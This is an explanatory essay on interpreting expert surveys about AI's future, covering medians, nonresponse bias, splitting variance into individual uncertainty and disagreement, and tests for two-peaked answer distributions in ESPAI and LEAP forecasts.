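# Reading expert disagreement about the future of AI

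## What the surveys ask and what a median leaves out

Surveys of AI experts ask people who study AI, build it or advise on it to forecast when machines will be able to do certain kinds of work, how widely people will use them, and how good or bad the results will be. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2009. Newspapers and policy reports usually give only one figure from each, such as the median year for human-level AI. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the respondent who gave it is the *median expert*. The median doesn't show how far apart the other answers were or whether they fell into distinct groups.

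Two invented panels of five people show how much a median can leave out. Each panelist names the year by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not to exist. Panel A answers 2043, 2045, 2047, 2049 and 2051. Panel B answers 2029, 2031, 2047, 2063 and 2065. Both panels have a median and mean of 2047.

Suppose an education ministry needs ten years to rebuild its job training and wants to finish by the time human-level AI arrives. If it goes by the median, it starts in 2037. For Panel A that is a decent plan, at most four years early or late by anyone's central estimate. On Panel B the plan suits only one of the five panelists, while two think it will finish at least 16 years too late and two at least 16 years too soon. A ministry that saw all five answers would probably do the cheap and reversible parts now and delay the expensive ones, instead of planning around the median. It would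 also try to learn what the two camps disagree about, in case evidence from the next few years could show which is closer to right.

The median answers to different questions can also come from different experts, so a set of medians may not describe anyone's opinion. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents divided their probability among five long-run outcomes of very capable AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median answers were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%, whereas one person's coherent answers would add up to 100%.

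### Who answers, and in what form

That paper reports the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the latest round, from 2024. Nearly all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are comparable at least in wording.

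In 2022 the ESPAI organizers invited researchers with recent papers at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people in 2023. The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid participants. Fifteen percent of those contacted responded.

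To keep the survey short, the organizers sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the main question about human-level AI, 774 answered a related question about jobs, and about 250 gave estimates for each of 39 narrower tasks. Random assignment keeps the smaller groups representative of everyone who took part. But the most extreme tenth of the answers about any one task comes from only about 25 of the survey's 2,778 respondents.

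The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, instead gives a chosen panel of 339 experts a new survey each month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The organizers sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and influential policy specialists. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words in all to explain their answers.

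Two comparison groups answer alongside them. One is made up of about 1,400 especially engaged members of the general public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The other is made up of *superforecasters*, generalists with an accurate record on short-range questions. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasts.

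On many LEAP questions, forecasters give percentiles of a quantity instead of a single guess. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's 50th percentile was 18% and the median 25th percentile was 9%, so the typical expert saw a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9%. Where respondents spread probability over several scenarios, Murphy and colleagues report averages, which add up to 100% and so avoid the problem in the 2016 table.

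LEAP also surveys the same people repeatedly, so when its median moves, a likely reason is that some of them changed their minds. ESPAI invites a new list of authors each round, so a shift between rounds can reflect both changes of opinion and differences in who responded.

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another.

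### From three answers to a curve

ESPAI has two questions about human-level AI. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task to a higher standard than people can, and at a lower cost. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to outperform people in every occupation, again at a lower cost. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so neither event requires employers to have replaced any workers.

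Respondents to either question give three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years, while the other half receive the years and fill in the probabilities. The format affects the answers, but in both cases the pairs are three points on a *cumulative forecast*, a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each year.

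The analysts have to draw the rest of the curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) divides this work into fitting a continuous distribution to each response and then aggregating the distributions. The ESPAI team fits each response with a gamma distribution, which belongs to a standard family of curves for waiting times, each set by two numbers, a shape and a scale.

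Take a respondent who gives FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. (These happen to be the median answers from 2016.) A gamma curve with shape 4 and a scale of 28 years comes close. Its formula, with $t$ the number of years from the survey, is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-x}\left(1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6}\right), \qquad x = \frac{t}{28}.$$

This curve gives probabilities of about 11%, 48% and 93% at 50, 100 and 200 years. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass exactly through three points, so small misses are normal. The same curve also gives a chance of about 0.6% within 20 years. The respondent never offered an opinion on that period, so the figure comes from the shape of the gamma family. The early and late ends of every fitted curve have the same weakness. It has little effect on a middle estimate, but it matters a good deal to anyone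 who wants to know how many experts take a very early date seriously.

In the second step, the team averages the heights of all the individual curves for each year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the averaged HLMI curve from the 2023 survey reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The FAOL curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116.

So the much-quoted 2047 is the year in which an average of many probability curves reaches 50%, and it need not match the date that the middle respondent would give. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a synthesis for decision-makers, gives 2047 as the survey's median. It also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the instruction about feasibility rules out that reading.

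The shaded band that Grace and colleagues draw around the averaged curve shows how precisely the survey has located the average, not how much respondents disagree. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because almost four times as many people took part, and Grace and colleagues warn in the caption against reading this as growing agreement. With enough respondents, it would shrink to almost nothing, however much they disagreed. The individual curves give a better idea of the disagreement. The post *2022 AI expert survey results* shows a large number of them on one chart, and they cover nearly all of it, so for almost any combination of year and probability, at least one respondent gave roughly that answer.

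### Who counts as an expert

ESPAI's rule for choosing experts is transparent but narrow. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that even the longer 2023 list of venues left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Other critics have found the rule too inclusive. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader doubted that everyone in such a broad group could be an expert. Another replied that the survey was aimed at machine learning researchers, and that nobody had meant "expert" to imply special knowledge of risk.

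That reply seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the answers. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape the technology. Only 10.3% of respondents told AI Impacts that they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

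The choice of experts makes little difference to the results among the groups that the organizers have compared. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 held opinions similar to those from the original two. In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed little, and rarely by a statistically significant amount. These comparisons don't resolve Mitchell's objection, because similar views at six technical venues don't show what people who publish at FAccT think.

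The gaps are larger when experts are compared with other groups. In a LEAP survey that began in April 2026, respondents predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters' earlier date is surprising because in the 2025 surveys they had expected slightly less progress than the experts. Merging the three groups would produce a median that depended mostly on how many people from each group had signed up.

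### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. A low response rate doesn't distort the results if the people who answer resemble those who don't. If they differ, nonresponse can distort the median and the spread of the answers in very different ways.

Suppose the panelists with the middle and latest forecasts in each invented panel don't respond to the survey. Panel A keeps 2043, 2045 and 2049, and its median falls by two years, to 2045. Panel B keeps 2029, 2031 and 2063, and its median falls by sixteen years, to 2031. The median depends more on who responds when a field is divided. If people with strong views on both sides are more willing to answer than people in between, the median may not move, but the field will look more divided than it is.

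AI Impacts has replied at length to the charge of participation bias, mostly to defend one result: the median respondent's 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. The main worry was that researchers already alarmed about AI were more likely to take the survey. AI Impacts answers that invitees could not easily have known it would ask about extinction, because the 2023 invitation gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress." Few people quit when they reached those questions, since 95% of those who answered anything got to the final page. On the response rate, AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, in which very large mailings like this one could expect closer to 10%.

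The best evidence in the reply is the median AI Impacts calculated for only those respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. It was also 5%, so the overall median is not that high because of people with a long-standing worry about the subject. This convincingly answers the usual criticism, though it cannot rule out other differences between those who replied and those who did not.

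The organizers also looked up demographic details for many non-respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the base rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Their lower response rate should make the sample's answers only slightly more spread out than the field's, because women were around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the base rate. They expected HLMI earlier, and their median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment were higher, so a sample with more of them would probably have shown earlier dates and more concern.

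Response bias can distort the spread of answers even when it barely changes the median. If a tenth of respondents hold the highest estimates of risk, and people with such views were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median sits at the 47th or 48th percentile of the answers received. On the extinction question, that would still be about 5%. But the high group would shrink from 10% of the sample to about 5% of the field.

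This also weakens AI Impacts' reassurance that AI safety researchers can be at most about 10% of respondents. That limit is reassuring about the median, but much less so about the top tenth of the answers, which a group of that size could in principle fill by itself. A natural test would be to repeat the check on low-interest respondents for the top and bottom tenths of the answers as well as the middle.

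LEAP has a different form of this problem. Its organizers picked the panel, so membership depends on whom they consider prominent and who agreed to join. A monthly survey that takes 44 minutes and calls for written reasons probably appeals more to people who think forecasting AI is worthwhile. Experts who regard it as guesswork may be scarce on the panel, and some of them might have given the widest ranges.

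## Uncertainty within each expert and disagreement between experts

A panel's pooled forecast can span many decades because each expert is unsure, because the experts disagree, or both. *Within-expert uncertainty* is the spread of one expert's probability distribution, and *between-expert disagreement* is the spread of the experts' central estimates. ESPAI and LEAP both collect several points on each person's distribution, so analysts can measure the two spreads separately.

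### Splitting the variance

Imagine picking one panelist at random and then drawing a year at random from that panelist's distribution. Write $I$ for the panelist and $Y$ for the year. The variance of $Y$, which is its average squared distance from the mean, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid I)]}_{\text{within experts}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid I])}_{\text{between experts}}$$

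This is the law of total variance. The within part is the average of the panelists' own variances, and the between part is the variance of their means. The law holds for distributions of any shape as long as the variances are finite. The two parts add up as variances, not as standard deviations (their square roots).

Suppose two experts forecast the arrival of HLMI. One centers on 2035 and the other on 2065, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each forecast has a variance of 100, so the within part is 100. Their means are each 15 years from the average of 2050, so the between part is 15², or 225. The total variance is 325, which gives a standard deviation of just over 18 years. If both experts instead centered on 2050 with a standard deviation of 18 years, the total would be nearly the same, but the within part would be 324 and the between part would be zero.

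The two pairs have the same pooled mean and standard deviation, so those figures alone can't distinguish their views. The early tails are also similar. If all four distributions are normal, the pooled probability of HLMI before 2030 is 15% for the split pair and 13% for the unsure pair. The difference is clearer in the middle, where the probability of HLMI arriving in the decade around 2050 is 14% for the split pair and 22% for the unsure pair.

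If someone could establish which member of the split pair was right, the standard deviation would fall from 18 years to 10, so it is worth finding out why the two disagree. The unsure pair already agree, so only new evidence about AI could narrow their forecast.

### LEAP's even split

Murphy and colleagues applied this method to LEAP's first three surveys, using the questions on which experts gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Like the ESPAI team, they fitted a curve to each answer, here a beta or gamma distribution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), they used nonlinear least squares, which picks the curve closest to the three percentiles. They then pooled the curves and split the variance into uncertainty within each expert, which made up 49% across all these questions, and disagreement between experts, which made up 51%.

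The table combines figures from Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute for four of the forecasts. All ranges are percentages of the quantity in the left-hand column.

| Quantity | Middle half of experts' central estimates | Median of experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles | Within-expert share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9 to 30 | 9 to 28 | 53% |
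| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 10 to 40 | 8 to 35 | 53% |
| New-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 10 to 50 | 10 to 43 | 48% |
| US electricity used for AI, 2040 | 8 to 20 | 6 to 20 | 54% |

The two ranges in each row are nearly the same, but they mean different things. For work hours, "9 to 30" means that a quarter of the experts had a central estimate of 9% or less and a quarter had one of 30% or more. "9 to 28" describes the uncertainty of a typical expert, who thought there was about an even chance that the true figure would fall in that range.

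The split between experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another depends on the question and the time horizon. For work hours, the pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the within-expert share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%. In standard deviations, the experts' own uncertainty grew from about 4.6 points to 16, and their disagreement grew proportionally more, from about 3.4 to 15. For drug sales, the within-expert share instead rose, from 41% for 2027 and 2030 to 48% for 2040.

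Among LEAP's members of the public, within-person uncertainty accounts for only 37% of the variation. A low share can come from wide disagreement between people or from narrow personal ranges. On ride-hailing, where the public's share was 34%, narrow personal ranges seem to be the main reason. The typical member of the public gave a range of 5% to 20%, about half as wide as the typical expert's. The public's central estimates were only slightly less spread out than the experts'.

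These shares are approximate. LEAP's respondents gave no estimates below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the tails come from fitted curves, and variance is very sensitive to tails because it squares distances. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and also publish the raw ranges. The problem would be worse for arrival dates, which have no upper limit. In a panel of a hundred people, a single respondent whose forecast centered on the year 2500 could account for most of the between-expert variance.

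LEAP's even split excludes yes-or-no questions, but the same law applies to them. If an expert gives an event a probability of $p$, the variance of that expert's forecast is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The experts' median answer was 60%, with quartiles of 30% and 81% and 10th and 90th percentiles of 10% and 95%.

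If five imaginary experts held those five views, the variance within experts would be 0.148 and the variance between them would be 0.099. Disagreement would make up only about 40% of the total variance, even with opinions running from 10% to 95%, because most of the experts would still be quite unsure what will happen. Disagreement could account for all of the variance only if every expert answered 0% or 100%.

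### What LEAP's AGI dates describe

In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. If this happens before 2100, experts expect it in 2050, "with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065."

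The two outer dates, 2039 and 2065, probably describe a typical expert's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not the spread of views across the panel. The institute's post doesn't explain how it calculated them, but Murphy and colleagues explain that in LEAP's reports, "the median expert gives an X% chance" usually refers to the median of the experts' own Xth percentiles. If the dates follow that convention, they don't show that half of the experts expect AGI between 2039 and 2065, or that a quarter expect it earlier. The share who think AGI is more likely than not by 2039 could be anywhere from almost none to almost half.

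The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with a 50% chance is closer to 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

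The Forecasting Research Institute once confused disagreement within a panel with one person's uncertainty. Its first LEAP survey asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the original report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is predicting a divided panel, and may think there is almost no chance that "rapid" will be the most common answer. After readers objected in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both the post and the report.

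Adamczewski shades the middle half of the curves because ESPAI's charts of individual curves don't quantify the disagreement between experts. For each year, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below the shaded band and a quarter gave one above it.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Two economists may differ about growth in 2030 because one expects much better AI than the other, or because they disagree about what the same AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters differ mostly for the first reason: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this claim in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) and reached the opposite conclusion.

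The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The team also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them were in the final sample.

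Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate 47.4% and the rapid 14.0%. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario.

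When forecasts vary by both scenario and forecaster, the law of total variance splits the variance into four parts. Two parts reflect forecasters' own uncertainty, one about which scenario will occur and the other about what will happen within it. The other two reflect disagreement between forecasters on the same two points. The table adds the uncertainty parts together and keeps the disagreement parts separate.

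| Economists' forecasts | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | Disagreement about which scenario will occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 | 85.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
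| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about outcomes within a scenario is around 50 times as large as disagreement about AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

The method explains why the capabilities figure is only 0.3%, even though a quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less and a quarter put it at 20% or more. The figure is the variance of the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario, multiplied by the square of the difference that scenario makes to expected growth. The published shares imply that the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points and that rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth. Disagreement over the scenario therefore moves growth forecasts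 by only about 0.08 points, while the total standard deviation is 1.5 points.

Disagreement about capabilities contributes little to these economists' disagreement about growth because they think even rapid progress would change growth only modestly. If they expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, and nothing else changed, the same differences in probability would move their forecasts by about 0.8 points. That would exceed all their other disagreement about growth, which comes to about 0.6 points. Cunningham's claim could still hold for people who expect AI to transform the economy once it is capable enough. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lack the people in industry with the most extreme views.

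The phrase "highly capable AI" is also too strong, because only about a third of the 16.1% comes from the rapid scenario. The rest is disagreement about growth if AI progress is slow or moderate, and some of that may have little to do with AI, since economists also disagree about aging populations and government policy.

The forecasts for 2050 are harder to interpret, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who agree that progress will be moderate until then can still expect very different AI by 2050. The method would count the resulting gap between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. This may partly explain why within-scenario disagreement about labor force participation rises from 11.6% for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050.

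A similar problem arises because the team collected 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so it had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. This probably matters little for growth in 2030. The median forecasts in the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, so even moving 40 percentage points of probability from one to the other would change an economist's expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

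Karger and colleagues also raise the objection that two people could picture different machines under the same label, because each scenario combines progress in research, coding, robotics and other areas. They reply that respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent, and that those who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. That is reassuring for 2030, and the study gives good evidence that learning how capable AI will be in 2030 would not bring these economists' growth forecasts for that year much closer together. It gives much weaker evidence about what divides people over 2050.

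### Why agreement is a poor measure of certainty

The spread of experts' forecasts can understate how uncertain the future is. Many surveys collect only one number from each person, and people often treat the spread of those numbers as a measure of that uncertainty. In the economists' growth forecasts, half of the central estimates for 2030 lay between 2.0% and 3.0%, but the typical economist's own range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, was 1.0% to 4.0%. Disagreement alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the full pooled forecast, which also includes each economist's own uncertainty.

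Forecasters agree more than their knowledge justifies because they share so much. They read the same statistics, use similar models and start from the same historical averages. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared error $s$ and an independent personal error $e$. Then

$$\text{average squared error} = E[s^2] + \operatorname{Var}(e),$$

but disagreement reveals only the second term. If everybody overlooks the same thing, their forecasts can be almost identical and all badly wrong. At the end of 2019 most professional forecasts of US growth in 2020 were close to 2%, and then the pandemic arrived and the economy shrank by about 2%. The forecasters' agreement was no protection, because none of them had seen the shock coming.

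The survey itself can add to the shared error. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently beside their questions, and they suggest that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. Two people who start from the same chart of past growth will tend to give similar answers, even if the chart is a poor guide to an economy with much better AI.

Different groups of AI forecasters have made the same errors. In a 2022 survey, experts and superforecasters both significantly underestimated AI progress by 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues. Forecasts from spring 2026 may also have been too low. LEAP participants predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups nearly agreed, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters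 and 3 for the public. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

Asking experts for ranges as well as central estimates lets them report doubts that they all share. But those ranges are also opinions and can be too narrow. A panel can agree on a date and the range around it, and still be overconfident about both. We can only check whether events fall inside experts' ranges as often as they should by using questions whose outcomes are known.

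### Differences between groups

The between-expert part consists of differences between group averages and differences among people in the same group. The survey data mostly contradict the common assumption in public debate that group averages differ widely, with optimistic engineers on one side and skeptical economists on the other.

Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's four groups of experts in pairs, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Each group had only 68 to 119 members, so the tests could have missed modest differences. The industry group also represents the leading AI companies poorly, because only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

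The gaps between experts and the other groups are larger but still modest. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, and faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. Experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts.

Even one of the biggest gaps between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the disagreement within each group. For the share of ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles in 2030, the median expert's central estimate was 20% and the median superforecaster's was 8%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 10% to 40%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 3% to 25%. With equal numbers from each group, the 12-point gap would account for roughly a tenth of the total disagreement, so knowing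 only that a forecaster was an expert would tell you very little about their answer.

The economic study shows the same pattern for 2030, with every group's median growth forecast at 2.4% or 2.5%. The medians differ more for growth around 2050 if AI progresses rapidly: 3.5% for economists, 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves far more than the economists did. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for economists, so many AI experts gave forecasts that would have been ordinary among economists.

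Where people studied has made a much bigger difference to their forecasts than their profession. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on ESPAI's first round, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America. A 44-year gap between two groups of equal size contributes 22², or 484, to the between-expert variance, more than twice as much as the split pair's disagreement over 2035 and 2065.

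The gap between regions of study could reflect many things, such as differences in training, in the local AI industry or in how people understood the definition of HLMI. LEAP is poorly suited to investigating this, because about two-thirds of its experts live in North America and its published comparisons are by profession. ESPAI's headline year depends partly on how many respondents studied in each region, and probably much less on their mix of professions.

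## Skewed and two-peaked distributions of answers

Variance measures how far apart experts' answers are but not how they are arranged. A between-expert standard deviation of 15 years could come from two camps centered on 2035 and 2065 or from one broad group whose answers peak around 2050, so readers need to see the shape of the distribution to tell which it is.

A distribution is *skewed* if one tail is longer than the other. A long tail of high values usually pulls the mean above the median, and a long tail of low values usually pulls it below. A distribution is *bimodal* if it has two peaks with few answers between them. *Polarization* is a stronger idea. It means that people belong to two opposing camps, each fairly united and far from the other. Researchers often use bimodality as a proxy for political polarization, as Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) note in *Z-Dip*. But a distribution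 can have two peaks without opposing camps, or only one peak despite them.

### How to tell whether there are two peaks

Statistics textbooks often give the combined heights of men and women as an example of a bimodal distribution. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, used US survey data to show that this distribution probably has only one peak. Men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of a little under 3 inches. Two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and the gap between men and women is slightly smaller than that. In the same way, two camps of AI forecasters centered on 2040 and 2058, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, would produce a combined distribution with only one peak.

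Histograms of small samples are bumpy, so they can appear to have two peaks when the underlying distribution has only one. Schilling and colleagues reprint a 1914 photograph of 175 college students lined up by height, which seems to show two peaks, although all the students were men. They also describe an experiment that drew 12 samples of 50 from a normal distribution. About eight of the 12 histograms could have passed for bimodal.

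The most common formal check is the dip test, from Hartigan and Hartigan's *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985). It uses the cumulative curve $F_n(x)$, the share of answers at or below $x$. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the curve for the data and the single-peaked curve that comes closest to it:

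$$D = \min_{G}\ \max_x\ |F_n(x) - G(x)|,$$

where $G$ can be any single-peaked distribution. If half the answers are 0 and half are 100, the dip is 0.25, the largest possible value. To judge a smaller dip, the analyst draws many samples of the same size from a flat distribution and counts how many have a dip at least as large. If fewer than 5% do, the analyst rejects the idea of a single peak. The test is cautious because samples from a flat distribution have larger accidental dips than samples from most single-peaked ones.

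To use a *mixture model*, the analyst fits the data with one normal curve, then with a weighted sum of two, and compares the fits after a penalty for the extra parameters. This method detects groups instead of peaks, so it could in principle separate the men from the women. But skew can easily lead it to indicate a second group that isn't there. In *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, Freeman and Dale (2012) ran 17,600 simulations with 250 to 2,000 answers each. When there was only one group, the mixture method indicated two 81% of the time, and the dip test never did. Four-fifths of those one-group simulations were skewed, which probably explains most of the errors. The dip test missed roughly 40% of the samples with two groups, though in some of these the groups were too close together to form two peaks.

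How many answers the dip test needs depends mostly on how far apart the groups are. With two groups of 50 set three standard deviations apart, the result is usually not significant, according to Maechler's software manual, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*. In Freeman and Dale's larger samples, a gap of three standard deviations was about enough for groups of equal size. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* puts the threshold at about 2.4 standard deviations for 31,000 answers.

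Small camps are much harder to detect. In Freeman and Dale's simulations without skew, a group with a quarter of the answers had to be about four standard deviations from the rest to be detected, a group with a tenth about five, and a group with a twentieth about seven. ESPAI's main questions have several hundred answers or more, so the test could probably detect two equal camps 30 years apart if each had a standard deviation of 10 years. It would probably miss a camp with a tenth of the respondents that was 40 years from everyone else.

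### Two peaks in forecasts of full automation

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI includes histograms of respondents' probabilities of FAOL by various years, taken from the curve fitted to each respondent's answers. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the probabilities are very low, with a tail of high ones. For 2080 and 2100, they form two big clusters, near 0% and near 100%, and Adamczewski calls opinion "extremely polarised." Most respondents are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived by 2500, with a tail of doubters. The HLMI histograms follow the same sequence but are less skewed and never have two strong peaks.

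Each cell in the table contains the 15th percentile, the median and the 85th percentile of the raw answers, before any curve fitting.

| Question | FAOL | HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 10, 40, 100 | 2, 5, 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20, 70, 200 | 7, 20, 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 35, 100, 500 | 15, 50, 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0%, 0%, 10% | 0%, 10%, 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 0%, 2%, 30% | 4%, 30%, 75% |
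| Chance within 40 years | not asked | 10%, 50%, 95% |
| Chance within 50 years | 0%, 10%, 60% | not asked |

The answers in years are so skewed that their means are useless. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000, compared with a median of 70. Only about 390 people answered in this format, so a single answer of 300 million years could account for nearly all of that mean.

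Most of the skew in the table disappears on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. For an even chance of FAOL, the 85th percentile is 130 years above the median, while the 15th percentile is 50 years below it. The ratios are much closer to symmetric, since the 85th percentile is 2.9 times the median and the median is 3.5 times the 15th percentile. A logarithmic scale is therefore better for looking for camps in these dates.

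The table also suggests that, if the histograms combine both formats as Adamczewski's overall curves do, the cluster near 100% for 2080 came mainly from people who filled in years. Among respondents who filled in probabilities, 85% gave FAOL at most a 60% chance within 50 years, or by 2073, so few of their curves can have been close to 100% by 2080. Among those who filled in years, about three in ten put their 90% date before 2080, based on interpolation between the published percentiles. Part of the apparent split between experts therefore comes from the two versions of the question. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that the answers vary so widely partly because they are highly sensitive to framing.

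### How one crowd can produce two peaks

Even without the difference in format, the two clusters would not necessarily mean that experts are split into two camps. Suppose experts' central years for FAOL follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years, and each expert's own forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 10 years. The central years have a single peak, so most experts are fairly near the middle.

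Suppose a survey asks for the probability of FAOL by the panel's middle year. An expert answers below 10% if their own central year is more than 12.8 years later, because a tenth of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. Across the panel, 12.8 years is only 0.43 standard deviations of the experts' central years, so a third of the experts have central years late enough to answer below 10%. By symmetry, another third answer above 90%, and the remaining third are spread between 10% and 90%.

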